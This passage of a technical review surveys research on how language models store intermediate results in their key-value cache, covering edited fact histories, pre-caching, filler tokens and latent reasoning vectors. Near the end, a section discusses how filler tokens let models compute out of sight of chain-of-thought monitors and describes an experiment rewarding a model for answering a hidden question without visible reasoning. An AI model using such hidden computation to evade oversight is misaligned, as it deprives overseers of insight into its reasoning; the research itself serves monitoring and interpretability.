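An edit removes the old fact, but in many applications the old fact stays in the text and a newer one follows. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues studied 600 such histories in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026). In one, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A later update names Stanton as the creator. The correct answer to "Who employs the creator?" is then Pixar, or Dark Horse Comics if the question is about the earlier records.

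Zhou and colleagues blocked all attention from the question to the old creator record, but kept the later entries, which the model had computed with the record visible. In a second condition, they also recomputed the later entries with the record hidden. In a third, they removed the hidden entries and moved the later ones up without changing their content. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the earlier records.

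| Model | Nothing hidden | Old record hidden | Hidden, later entries rebuilt | Hidden, later entries moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 74.0 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8 | 80.2 | 60.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0 | 82.3 | 44.8 | 82.2 |

Rebuilding the later entries lowered accuracy by 20 to 41 percentage points, while moving them lowered it very little. The later entries must therefore have contained relations that the model had drawn from the hidden record. The same relations interfered with answering questions about the present. Rebuilding the entries raised accuracy on those questions from 84.2% to 95.7% in Qwen3-32B and from 86.3% to 93.7% in Qwen3-4B.

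This is good independent evidence that later entries hold derived information, here in histories with chains of two to four facts. But hiding only the record lowered scores by 6 to 15 points, so the models had also been reading it directly. That result is evidence against any general claim that the original entries hardly matter.

Models also fail to store things they will clearly need. In another task, one record says "Duration = 12 hours", and a later one gives the number 18 and says to use the earlier unit. When Zhou and colleagues hid the first record, six of eight models gave fewer complete answers. Two of the six, both Gemma models, mostly gave the right quantity but then failed to stop. The other four left out the unit or got it wrong. With the first record hidden, Qwen3-32B gave a complete answer in 36 of 60 cases. It did so in all 60 when only the old number was hidden, and in three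 when it reread the text without the first record. Its later cache entries therefore seem to have supplied the unit in about half the cases.

### Stored but not always used

Whether a model uses a stored result can depend on small details of wording. In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) had Qwen3-8B read "register S is online" and later "M mirrors S". They removed the first statement's cached entries and asked about M. When the answer changed between paired prompts that differed only in the removed statement, it followed the removed value in 99 cases and the opposite value in none. In a larger repeat, the answer changed in 131 of 256 pairs and followed the removed value in 130 of those.

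Cai and Cai then tried 16 ways of expressing such a link. The models interpreted nearly all of them correctly when the full text was available. With the source removed, Qwen3-8B was right 94% of the time for "was made consistent with" but only 52% for "was written from", where guessing gives 50%. Yet a linear probe on the stored values identified the state with an accuracy of at least 0.99 for every wording, so the model had stored the result even when it did not use it. The probe could succeed only if the model had looked up the right source, because the prompts contained two sources in opposite states and the later statement named one of them at random.

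Cai and Cai also found that recovery was strong for a choice between two states, fell towards chance for four or eight states, and was zero for three-digit numbers. The decisions in Li's work were also between two actions. The answers in Mao and colleagues' task were longer numbers, but they remained visible in the table, so the stored information only had to indicate the right row.

In 1,269 tests on natural long conversations, Cai and Cai found no sign that later mentions contained the withheld answer. So the evidence for stored conclusions comes mainly from constructed prompts, in which one statement explicitly depends on another.

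### Storage for later use or a by-product

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why they would store anything for much later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one token because it will be useful at later ones, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful at later tokens too.

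Wu and colleagues changed the training to separate the two. Normally, training uses the error at a late token to adjust both the computation at that token and the vectors stored at earlier tokens. "Myopic" training blocks the second adjustment. A myopic model can still learn to read earlier vectors, but it isn't trained to make those vectors useful to later tokens. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must matter.

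The first test was a task that requires a model to compute values before it needs them. The model reads random numbers and must sometimes output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. An ordinary two-layer model computes each sine when it reads the number and adds them up later. When the task required these sums 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

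On natural text, myopic training raised the loss only slightly. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a model that couldn't read earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the reduction in loss that comes from reading earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, although pre-caching mattered more in larger Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

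These results are inconclusive about stored decisions. The training texts had only 64 tokens, too few to contain both a rule and a distant decision. An average over all tokens is also weak evidence about the rare tokens whose prediction depends on a conclusion drawn much earlier. The larger models had started from ordinary training, so they may have retained behavior that myopic training alone would not have produced.

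*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, called circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a computation helps predict the next token at some positions, the model will also carry it out at others where it doesn't help. The results can therefore be stored even if training doesn't reward storing them.

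Rofin and colleagues estimated how much pre-caching and circuit sharing each contributed to a small transformer's representation of squares that had no bearing on the next legal move, after it was trained on moves in the board game Othello. The 95% interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching and 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing, so sharing probably contributed more. But pre-caching was necessary for another task, where a model had to mark tokens that followed the letter A, much as an induction head's key does. Two-layer models with myopic training couldn't learn this task.

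Li cites Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) for the observation that a model can hold a planned rhyme word at a line break, several tokens before the word appears at the end of the next line. This looks like storage for later use, but a plan for the end of a line could also help to predict its first word. The line break could therefore hold the plan even if training had rewarded only next-token prediction there.

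Li's stored decisions are harder to explain as breadcrumbs, because knowing whether to refuse a refund hardly helps to predict the token after the full stop that ends a rule. That token is usually a line break or the number of the next rule. Circuit sharing could still explain the stored decisions, since the same weights must produce the decision at the end of the prompt.

The stored information is useful in any case. Li placed a user profile either before or after a conversation and had Qwen3-4B reason about it. With a profile of 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 16 percentage points higher when the profile came first, although it was then farther from the question. With 2,000 tokens, the order made no difference. The model had presumably done part of the reasoning while reading the conversation, but the comparison can't show whether training rewarded it for doing so. Repeating Li's patches on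 a model trained myopically from the start would test that directly.

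## Intermediate values stored at filler tokens

In Li's prompts, the positions that held the model's conclusion were often punctuation marks, which have little content of their own. Filler tokens are dots, counting numbers or similar sequences placed between a question and its answer. They have no content of their own and are the same for every question, yet some models answer more accurately with them. If a model works on the question at these positions, later tokens can get the results only from the cache, because the text doesn't contain them.

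### From no benefit to measurable gains

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues asked whether a chain of thought helps merely because its extra tokens give the model more computation. They replaced the written reasoning with strings of "..." tokens, up to the length of the longest chain of thought they had collected for the question. The filler tokens gave no benefit over answering directly.

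A year later, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use dots. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of two-digit codes, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27. The model must decide whether any three codes have first digits that sum to a number ending in 0 and second digits that do the same. Here 10, 73 and 27 qualify, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. With dots before the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy. Models without dots had low accuracy on the harder versions, even after five times as many training steps.

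To solve 3SUM with dots, a model could have each dot attend to one pair of inputs and store their sum, for example 83 for 10 and 73. In the next layer, the dot would attend to the inputs again and check whether one of them brings the sum to zero, as 27 does. The token that predicts the answer would then only have to find a dot with a match. The model learned to use dots only when its training also included written chains of thought that listed such independent pair sums. It did not learn to use them from chains in which later steps relied on earlier ones.

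Dots add positions to the computation but no layers. Suppose a dot's residual vector contains a result after layer 10. Later tokens can read it from the dot's cache entry in layer 11, so anything they compute from it is in their own vectors after layer 11 at the earliest. Each further step that reads a result from another position takes at least one more layer, however many dots there are. A chain of thought removes this limit because the model feeds each written token back in at the bottom layer. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer with filler stays within the complexity class TC⁰ (roughly, problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve), while a long enough chain of thought can take it beyond that class.

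Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler without special training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found in 2025 and 2026 that several newer models benefit without it. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that require three linked facts rose from 18% to 34% with 300 counting tokens. Other researchers still train models to use filler, as in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026), where blocks of filler tokens serve as a workspace.

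### Four tasks with known intermediate values

Greenblatt's models were closed, so outside researchers couldn't inspect their caches. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found similar gains in two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (one trillion). They chose tasks whose intermediate values are known. Each prompt began with five solved examples that also contained filler, and the model had to answer immediately.

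| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% to 72% | – |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% to 24.1% | 27.3% to 35.6% |
| Letter of a retrieved name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 31.1% to 61.0% | 18.4% to 36.4% |

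The equations also include irrelevant variables, and Kimi K2 got a slightly easier version. The task doesn't involve recalling facts. In the example, the model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and then 129. These four short steps can fit within DeepSeek V3's 61 layers, so the large gain is consistent with the limit on depth.

Dots, counting numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 percentage points worse on the one-fact task. Filler before the question didn't help. Another large open model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI trained to reason in writing. When the researchers suppressed its written reasoning, filler raised its accuracy on equations from 31% to 46%. Kimi K2.5 could also write the filler itself. In the 71% of attempts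 in which it followed the required format, its accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

Counting filler gave DeepSeek V3 a net gain of three points on two-fact sums. Of the 1,500 answers, 135 changed from wrong to right, and the significance level that Brauer and colleagues report implies that about 85 changed from right to wrong. Filler therefore affects how the model handles many of these questions, but it often makes the answer worse.

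### Tracing one sum through the filler

Brauer and colleagues illustrate their findings with a question that asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of iridium, 77, and bromine, 35. The model has to retrieve both numbers and add them to get 112. They first measured attention, using simpler questions that ask for one fact. Without filler, the token that predicts the answer directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question, at layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3 to 4% at the same layer, while ten dots received 13% and 100 dots received 18%. The filler tokens in turn directed 5 to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and late filler tokens directed about 20% to earlier ones.

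This pattern would let information pass from the question to the filler dots and then to the answer. But attention weights don't show what information a head copies, and the dots could be acting partly as attention sinks.

The second kind of evidence comes from the logit lens. At every layer and position, Brauer and colleagues checked whether the number with the highest score was one of the three values. In the questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots, these were the clearest readings:

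| Value | In the example | Position | Layer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First addend | 77 | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second addend | 35 | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | 112 | Where the model predicts the answer | 59 | 88.5% |

The first addend thus appears at an earlier position than the second, but both appear at nearly the same depth, more than three quarters of the way through the model. The sum appears in the last layers. Finding the sum there is less informative than finding the addends, because a model about to answer "112" must represent 112 in some form at that point. For the same reason, the correct sum can hardly be the top number just before a wrong answer.

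The addends remain readable even when the model answers incorrectly. When Brauer and colleagues pooled the readings from all filler positions, the addends were the two highest-ranked numbers in 55.4% of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers, compared with 34.0% of its correct ones. The sum was in the top two in 2.0% of wrong answers and 21.7% of correct ones. So in many failures the model had retrieved both addends but apparently hadn't added them. For questions about capital cities, by contrast, the city's name was harder to find when the answer was wrong, which suggests that retrieval had sometimes failed.

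For the equations, Brauer and colleagues compared filler with a written solution. With 25 dots, the intermediate values appeared across the filler, in the same order of depth as when the model answered immediately. In a written solution, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the view that dots give the model more positions for its usual single pass without adding sequential steps. The comparison is visual and covers a single task.

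### Replacing the filler entries

The logit lens can't show whether the cache entries preserve 77 and 35 or whether the answer depends on them. To test this, Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on a donor question and a target question. In every layer, they replaced the target's cache entries at the filler positions with the donor's, then let the model predict the next token.

DeepSeek V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which caches compressed vectors and expands them into keys and values. Brauer and colleagues refer only to the key-value cache, so it is unclear whether they exchanged the compressed vectors or the expanded keys and values. This should make little difference, because expanding the donor's compressed vector produces the donor's keys and values, provided that the patch also includes the small, separately stored part of the key that encodes position. Either way, the patch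 can't show whether the keys or the values carry the numbers.

For two-fact sums, the donor and target shared one addend. A suitable donor for the example would be gold plus bromine (79 + 35 = 114). If the filler entries carry the first addend, the patch should make "114" more likely. The table shows how far the donor's answer rose in rank among all possible next tokens, where rank 1 is the model's output. A full swap means the model gave the donor's answer.

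| Entries replaced | Initial rank of the donor's answer | Places gained | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact: all filler (100 dots) | 96 | 85 | 13% |
| Equations: all filler (100 dots) | 236 | 221 | 6.4% |
| First addend: all 53 filler positions | 88 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First addend: 12 positions where it is readable | 88 | 65 | 4.4% |
| First addend: the other 41 positions | 88 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second addend: all 53 filler positions | 90 | 58 | 2.8% |
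| Second addend: 16 positions where it is readable | 90 | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second addend: the other 37 positions | 90 | 12 | 0.2% |

On one-fact questions, the donor's answer moved from rank 96 to rank 11, and on equations it moved from 236 to 15. For the first addend, 12 of the 53 positions produced 93% of the rise in rank, so 77 affects the answer mainly through the positions where the logit lens finds it. Brauer and colleagues counted a position as readable if the addend was the top number there in more than 15% of examples. Stricter thresholds left fewer positions and weakened the result, so each addend is probably spread over several tokens.

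A large rise in rank can leave the output unchanged. Suppose "112" has a score of 20 before softmax, while "114" has a score of 10 and ranks behind 87 other tokens. Patching the filler entries might raise the score of "114" to 15 and move it past 65 of those tokens, but "112" would still be e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. In such a case, the filler entries affect the scores, but other information still determines the answer.

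The model can also get that information elsewhere. The token that predicts the answer can still attend to the target's question. The description of the method also suggests that the few formatting tokens between the filler and the answer, including "Answer:", kept their old entries, which would contain whatever the model had already read from the target's filler. If the two questions differ in length, the donor's keys also carry the rotation for slightly different positions, which would weaken the patch. Some donors had the wrong answer to begin with. On one-fact questions, the rate of full swaps rose from 13% to 22% in pairs where the donor's answer was right and the target's was wrong.

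The donor's specific number may not account for all of the rise in rank. A patch that disrupts the calculation could make the model less certain and raise the rank of many numbers at once. The patch did disrupt the calculation on equations, where it changed 34.7% of answers but only 6.4% became the donor's answer. Disruption alone probably doesn't explain these full swaps, since the model would rarely produce the donor's exact answer by chance. Measuring how far unrelated numbers rise would show how much of the effect is specific to the donor's number.

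### Whether work on the question explains the gain

The patches show that the answer depends on what the filler entries contain, but they don't prove that this content is why accuracy improves. A model might use the filler for a calculation it could have done as well without it. In DeepSeek V3, accuracy on two-fact sums improved by only three percentage points, although the addends could be read from the filler entries and affected the answer.

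One way to test whether a model works on a problem at filler tokens is to prevent those tokens from attending to the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, ran this test on Qwen3-235B with products of two four-digit numbers. When the prompt contained no solved examples, accuracy was 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with counting tokens as filler. When the counting tokens couldn't attend to anything before them, accuracy was still 60.7%. In this case the model can't have worked on the problem at the filler positions. The filler may have helped by changing how later tokens distributed their attention or by increasing their distance from the question.

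The difference in accuracy is small for a sample of 1,000 problems, but the log probability of the correct answer rose by almost the same amount with and without the block (0.64 and 0.63). This result comes from a different model and task than Brauer and colleagues used, and it doesn't contradict their patching results. Repeating the block on their equations, where filler helped most, would show how much of that gain depends on the filler tokens attending to the question.

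Baherwani and colleagues also found that the benefit varies widely between models. They tested 13 models with counting tokens after ten solved examples. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable because the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of cases when asked to count first, and the researchers discarded those answers, which probably left the easier problems.

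The type of filler mattered more than in the work of Brauer and colleagues. In Qwen3-235B, the filler sequences that reduced accuracy most when the prompt had no solved examples gave the best results when it had five or ten. Using a list of animals as filler reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to nearly zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote long texts. Differences like these have more to do with how a model interprets its prompt than with how it calculates.

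Baherwani and colleagues then asked how animal names help Qwen3-235B more than Fibonacci numbers do in a task that involves counting the variables in code. They replaced the residual vectors at the Fibonacci numbers with those from the animal names, one layer at a time. This recovered a fraction of the accuracy difference equal to 0.95 at layer 0, 1.14 at layer 30, 0.54 at layer 50 and −0.13 at layer 70. They conclude that the benefit arises in early layers.

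A patch at layer 0 is nearly the same as replacing the words, so it would recover the difference wherever the useful computation took place. A patch at layer 50 changes only the cached entries above it. Recovery fell steadily as the patch moved from layer 30 to layer 70, which suggests that later tokens read the useful entries mainly in those middle layers.

A linear probe gives more direct evidence that filler positions can contain information about the answer. Baherwani and colleagues trained one on the residual vector averaged across the filler. At layer 75, it predicted the correct count in 70.0% of cases for animal names and 54.7% for Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. A comparison probe without filler scored 56.0%. Probing or patching a single filler position showed no meaningful effect, so the information seems to be spread over many tokens.

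### Decoding the values without labels

To find 77 and 35 with the logit lens, Brauer and colleagues had to know which numbers to look for. An auditor who wants to find out what a model computed wouldn't know this. They therefore developed a procedure that requires neither the correct values nor any training:

1. Run the model and save the residual vector at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in layers 30 to 60, where it is more reliable. This gives a probability for each of about 129,000 tokens.
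3. For each layer and position, subtract the token's average probability across all examples, and keep the tokens with the highest remainders.
4. Add up each token's remainders over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
5. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

If P_e(t) is the probability of token t in example e at a given layer and position, the total score is

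S_e(t) = sum over layers and positions of [P_e(t) − average of P(t) over all examples]

The subtraction removes tokens that the lens finds in every example. Suppose "Answer" has a probability of 0.30 for every question, while "77" has 0.20 for the iridium question and 0.01 on average. Subtracting the averages leaves 0 for "Answer" and 0.19 for "77", so only "77" stands out. The subtraction can also remove useful tokens when the filler consists of numbers. With counting filler, it reduced how often one judge found both addends in its first ten guesses from 90.6% to 79.1%.

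The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they saw neither the question nor the answer. The table shows how often the correct value was in the top two, either of the list itself or of the judge's guesses. For two-fact sums, both addends had to be in the top two. Direct scoring counted only numbers for numerical tasks and only words for names.

| Task and model | Directly in the list | Haiku | Sonnet |
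|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter task, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter task, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

Brauer and colleagues summarise their results as finding the right value in 82 to 94% of cases with the better judge and 35 to 85% without a judge, across both models and all four tasks. But they report one-fact addition and equations only for DeepSeek V3, so these ranges cover six of the eight combinations of model and task, and only questions that the model answered correctly. When a judge received the list from a different question, it found the right value in about 1% of cases, so it wasn't just guessing numbers that are common in the task.

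Two further controls show what Sonnet contributes on two-fact sums. When the researchers removed everything but the numbers from the list, Sonnet's success rate fell from 82.3% to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3 and from 90.0% to 73.1% for Kimi K2. These figures are close to the direct rates, so Sonnet's advantage comes from the words in the list, such as names of elements. When they kept the words but replaced the two addends with random numbers, Sonnet still found both addends in 39.2% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2.

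Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects from candidates in the list and doesn't generate them. The last result only partly supports this. If the list contains "iridium" and "bromine", a judge that knows chemistry can work out their atomic numbers, 77 and 35, without seeing either one. The question also names the elements, so finding those names in the filler doesn't show that the model had retrieved their atomic numbers. The direct rates are therefore the better evidence for two-fact sums.

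The equations avoid this problem because their variable names are nonsense and give a judge no clues. The value of the variable that the question asks about, 79 in the example, was among the top five numbers in 95% of cases. The next value in the chain, here 158, was among them in 86% of cases, and the final answer in 65%. The earlier values, here 100 and 50, were among them in only 42% and 22% of cases, respectively. The procedure therefore recovers the later part of the calculation better than the beginning.

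The method still assumes some knowledge of the task. The average in step 3 requires many prompts of similar form, and the instructions for sums tell the judge to look for two numbers. An auditor with only one unusual prompt would find it harder to separate a hidden value from formatting.

### What this means for monitoring written reasoning

Developers and researchers hope to detect unwanted behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Filler is an extreme case where this can't work, because the visible text is the same whatever the model computes. Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler could help a model satisfy a hidden numerical condition alongside its visible task. Brauer and colleagues show that someone with access to the model's internal states can still recover much of the computation done over filler, at least on tasks that break down into clear steps.

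The intermediate values were all single numbers or names, which have tokens in the vocabulary. A goal or an intention to deceive has no such token, although a judge might infer it from related words. The logit lens also misses information in attention patterns or in directions of the residual stream that don't correspond to vocabulary tokens. Another readout, the Jacobian lens, accounts for how a vector affects later layers on average. It found the three values of two-fact sums at the same layers and positions, at rates within two percentage points of the logit lens's.

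Most of the internal analyses used models with weights compressed to four bits. The two-fact results for DeepSeek V3 were similar at eight bits. Both addends ranked among the top ten numbers in 63.6% of cases, compared with 63.1% at four bits. The share of cases in which they were the top two fell from 34.0% to 28.6%.

None of the models was under pressure to hide its calculations from the lens. A model that had learned to hide them might store values in a form the lens can't read, so Brauer and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. A row of dots would look suspicious to someone reading the output, but ordinary-looking reasoning that also served as filler for another task would be harder to notice.

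Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to do something similar. They gave it two questions and rewarded it for answering the second correctly while either writing little about it or showing no sign of it in its reasoning about the first. The model earned the reward in other ways, such as padding its explanation of the first question. When the researchers deleted that explanation or replaced it with random tokens, they found no sign that it had carried information about the second question. Training the model directly with filler didn't produce a lasting advantage from filler either. These failures are mildly reassuring, but they come from one model and a few reward schemes.

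The limit on depth also helps monitors, because the model must still write something down when a problem has more dependent steps than its layers can handle. Problems below that limit may not need filler. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems and 98.5% of the multiplications with neither filler nor written reasoning, although Baherwani and colleagues had to discard any answers in which it reasoned in writing. An auditor who decoded only the filler positions would miss such calculations, which take place at the question and answer tokens.

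## Intermediate results in latent reasoning steps

In latent reasoning, the model uses its output vector at one position as the input at the next, without choosing a word in between. Each step therefore passes the previous step's output through all the layers again, whereas filler tokens give the model more positions to work at but no more layers.

### How CODI reasons in six vectors

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, trained small models to reason this way about grade-school math problems. After the question, the model goes through these steps:

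1. It processes a marker that opens the latent reasoning. The output of the last layer at this marker is the first latent vector.
2. A small two-layer network adjusts the vector, and the model takes the result as its input at the next position, where a word's embedding would normally go. The output there is the second latent vector.
3. The model repeats this until it has fed six vectors back in.
4. It processes a marker that closes the reasoning, and then writes the answer.

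Every layer stores a key and a value at each latent position, as it would for a word. The closing marker has the same embedding for every problem, so the latent steps can affect the answer only through these keys and values. The model doesn't use the output at the last latent position, a seventh vector, because the next input is the closing marker instead.

A latent vector enters the cache one position after the model produces it, because each layer computes its keys and values from its input. If the third latent vector represents the number 8, the keys and values at the next position can encode the 8 in every layer. At the position that produced the vector, they can encode it only in upper layers, and only if the model computed the 8 before the last layer.

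No one tells the model what the vectors should contain. It learns two tasks at once. As the teacher, it reads a written solution and then gives the answer, and as the student, it gives the answer after the latent steps. A third part of the training loss pulls the student's residual vectors towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". If h^l is the vector at layer l and the model has M layers, this part is

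L_KD = (1/M) × sum over all l of |h^l_teacher − h^l_student|

The teacher's vector at the colon already contains information from the written steps, so the student has to get equivalent information from its latent positions or the question. Without this term, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues left the last step out of the written solutions because the teacher could copy the answer from it. Including that step reduced accuracy to 31.7%.

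GPT-2 did about as well with latent steps as with written reasoning (44.1%). Among the problems it solved, the expected intermediate results were among the five highest-scoring tokens for the latent vectors in 97.1% of problems with one intermediate result and 75.0% of those with three.

### Whether the latent steps improve the answer

Shen and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 1B scored 55.6% on GSM8K when trained with CODI and 30.9% when trained to answer directly. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues objected in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (December 2025) that only the CODI version had seen written solutions in training. They therefore trained a single model to answer directly, after latent steps, or after written reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated this with their own training run in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*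 (2026).

| Test, all with Llama 3.2 1B | Direct | Latent | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (Cywinski and colleagues) | 36.7% | 41.6% | 42.1% |
| MultiArith (Cywinski and colleagues) | 67.8% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| SVAMP (Cywinski and colleagues) | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| CommonsenseQA (Cywinski and colleagues) | 67.2% | 66.9% | 64.8% |
| GSM8K (Dilgren and Wiegreffe) | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |

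So most of the original 25-point advantage came from training. On GSM8K, the remaining advantage is 4.9 points in one run and −2.4 in the other. With 1,319 test problems, the negative figure could be due to chance, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a gain of 5.9 points in GPT-2. The clearest benefit in the table is on MultiArith, a set of simple problems with several steps.

### The values 8 and 16

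To find out what the latent vectors contain, Cywinski and colleagues used 20 templates for three-step problems, filled with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The expected steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. Most other readings had low probabilities and made little sense. The final answer, 24, did not appear, which is consistent with training on written solutions that stopped before the last step. Across 1,000 problems, both intermediate values had high probabilities at these two vectors even when the model's answer was wrong. Brauer and colleagues saw something similar with filler, where the two addends were readable in many sums the model got wrong.

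Cywinski and colleagues then replaced one latent vector at a time with an average over other problems with the same intermediate values, an average over problems with different values, or a random vector. At the third and fifth vectors, averages with different values clearly lowered accuracy, while averages with the same values left it unchanged. Neither average affected accuracy at the other vectors. Even random vectors didn't lower accuracy in the last two positions, so the model had apparently finished using its latent steps once it had the second value.

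A patch could lower accuracy simply by confusing the model. To rule this out, Cywinski and colleagues replaced the fifth vector with an average for another specific value and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. In the team problem, for example, replacing the vector for 16 with one for 20 should change the answer to 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than it did without a patch or with a random vector, even when the average came from other templates, but still in only a modest share of cases. The prompt still implied the original answer, and the researchers found that the model can partly work out the intermediate values and the answer from the prompt alone.

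They therefore also removed the numbers from the prompt by replacing its activations with averages over 50 versions of the same template. These averages preserved the type of problem but not its specific numbers, and the model almost never answered correctly. Inserting the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact prompt. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values raised accuracy equally well, but vectors with different values did not raise it at all.

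This is the best evidence that the two numbers themselves matter, since the averaged vectors had little else in common with the problem. However, with these vectors the model reached only about a third of its original accuracy. The last step of the team problem needs only 8 and 16, but a problem whose last step also uses a number from the prompt can't be solved this way.

Cywinski and colleagues describe the work as a short research sprint on a small model that mainly does math. The model learned to reason in words at the same time, which may have made it more likely to use vectors that the logit lens can read.

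### Replacing a vector or its cache entries

These patches changed the cache indirectly. When researchers overwrite a latent vector before the model processes it, every layer computes a new key and value at that position. But these entries also depend on the prompt and the earlier latent positions, which still belong to the original problem. Patching a vector for 20 into the team problem therefore doesn't reproduce the donor problem's entries. Later latent steps also change, because the model computes them after the replacement.

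With a direct cache patch, researchers can insert the donor's own keys and values and leave the later latent entries unchanged. Cywinski and colleagues came closest to this in a variant that also replaced the residual vectors at the fifth position in every layer. The model then computes the keys and values at that position from the inserted vectors, regardless of the prompt. This variant also produced the predicted answers at a rate well above that of a random vector.

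Informal experiments from 2026 used the same trained model to examine the cache itself, starting with readouts of the latent vectors. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2* applied a tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, and detected the final answer most often at steps 2 and 4. If the count starts at zero, these are the third and fifth vectors. Cywinski and colleagues had found no final answer in the latent vectors, but the tuned lens may be less precise. In a later test on a problem whose answer was 360, it produced near misses such as 350 and 720.

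The post then reports a steering experiment, which involved adding a vector to the model's internal state to change its behavior. Each vector was the difference between the average states at two latent steps. When a vector was added to the residual stream, the model needed one more latent step before the closing marker could read the effect. The model did worse with steering than without it, and at later steps these vectors did no better than a random one.

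Adding average differences in keys and values directly to the cache, just before the model read it at the closing marker, had more varied effects. Most differences gave lower accuracy than random vectors, but six raised accuracy above the unsteered model's when added, and four others when subtracted. When the model took one more latent step after the change, the result again matched that of a random vector.

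The improvements are weak evidence. Six latent steps give 15 pairs, each with two signs and several strengths, so a few combinations would probably beat the unsteered model by chance. A difference between average keys also mixes content with position unless researchers first undo the positional rotation. More importantly, averaging over many problems cancels out their particular numbers. A steering vector made from these averages can't replace 16 with 20, so its failure doesn't count against the finding that these values are in the cache.

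The author also looked for the main directions of variation. In the latent vectors, the two strongest directions separated odd from even steps, but the keys and values showed no such grouping. Shen and colleagues had already noticed that readable results tend to alternate with seemingly meaningless vectors, and a workshop paper had proposed that the model alternates between storing numbers and calculating with them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not find this alternation to be general, since their Llama model trained with CODI showed no clear sign of it.

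### Recovering a whole line of reasoning

In the team problem, researchers knew which values to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a method for problems whose solution is unknown. They illustrate it with a problem in which Ali has 22 medals, his friend Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. Asked for the total number given out, the model answers 390.

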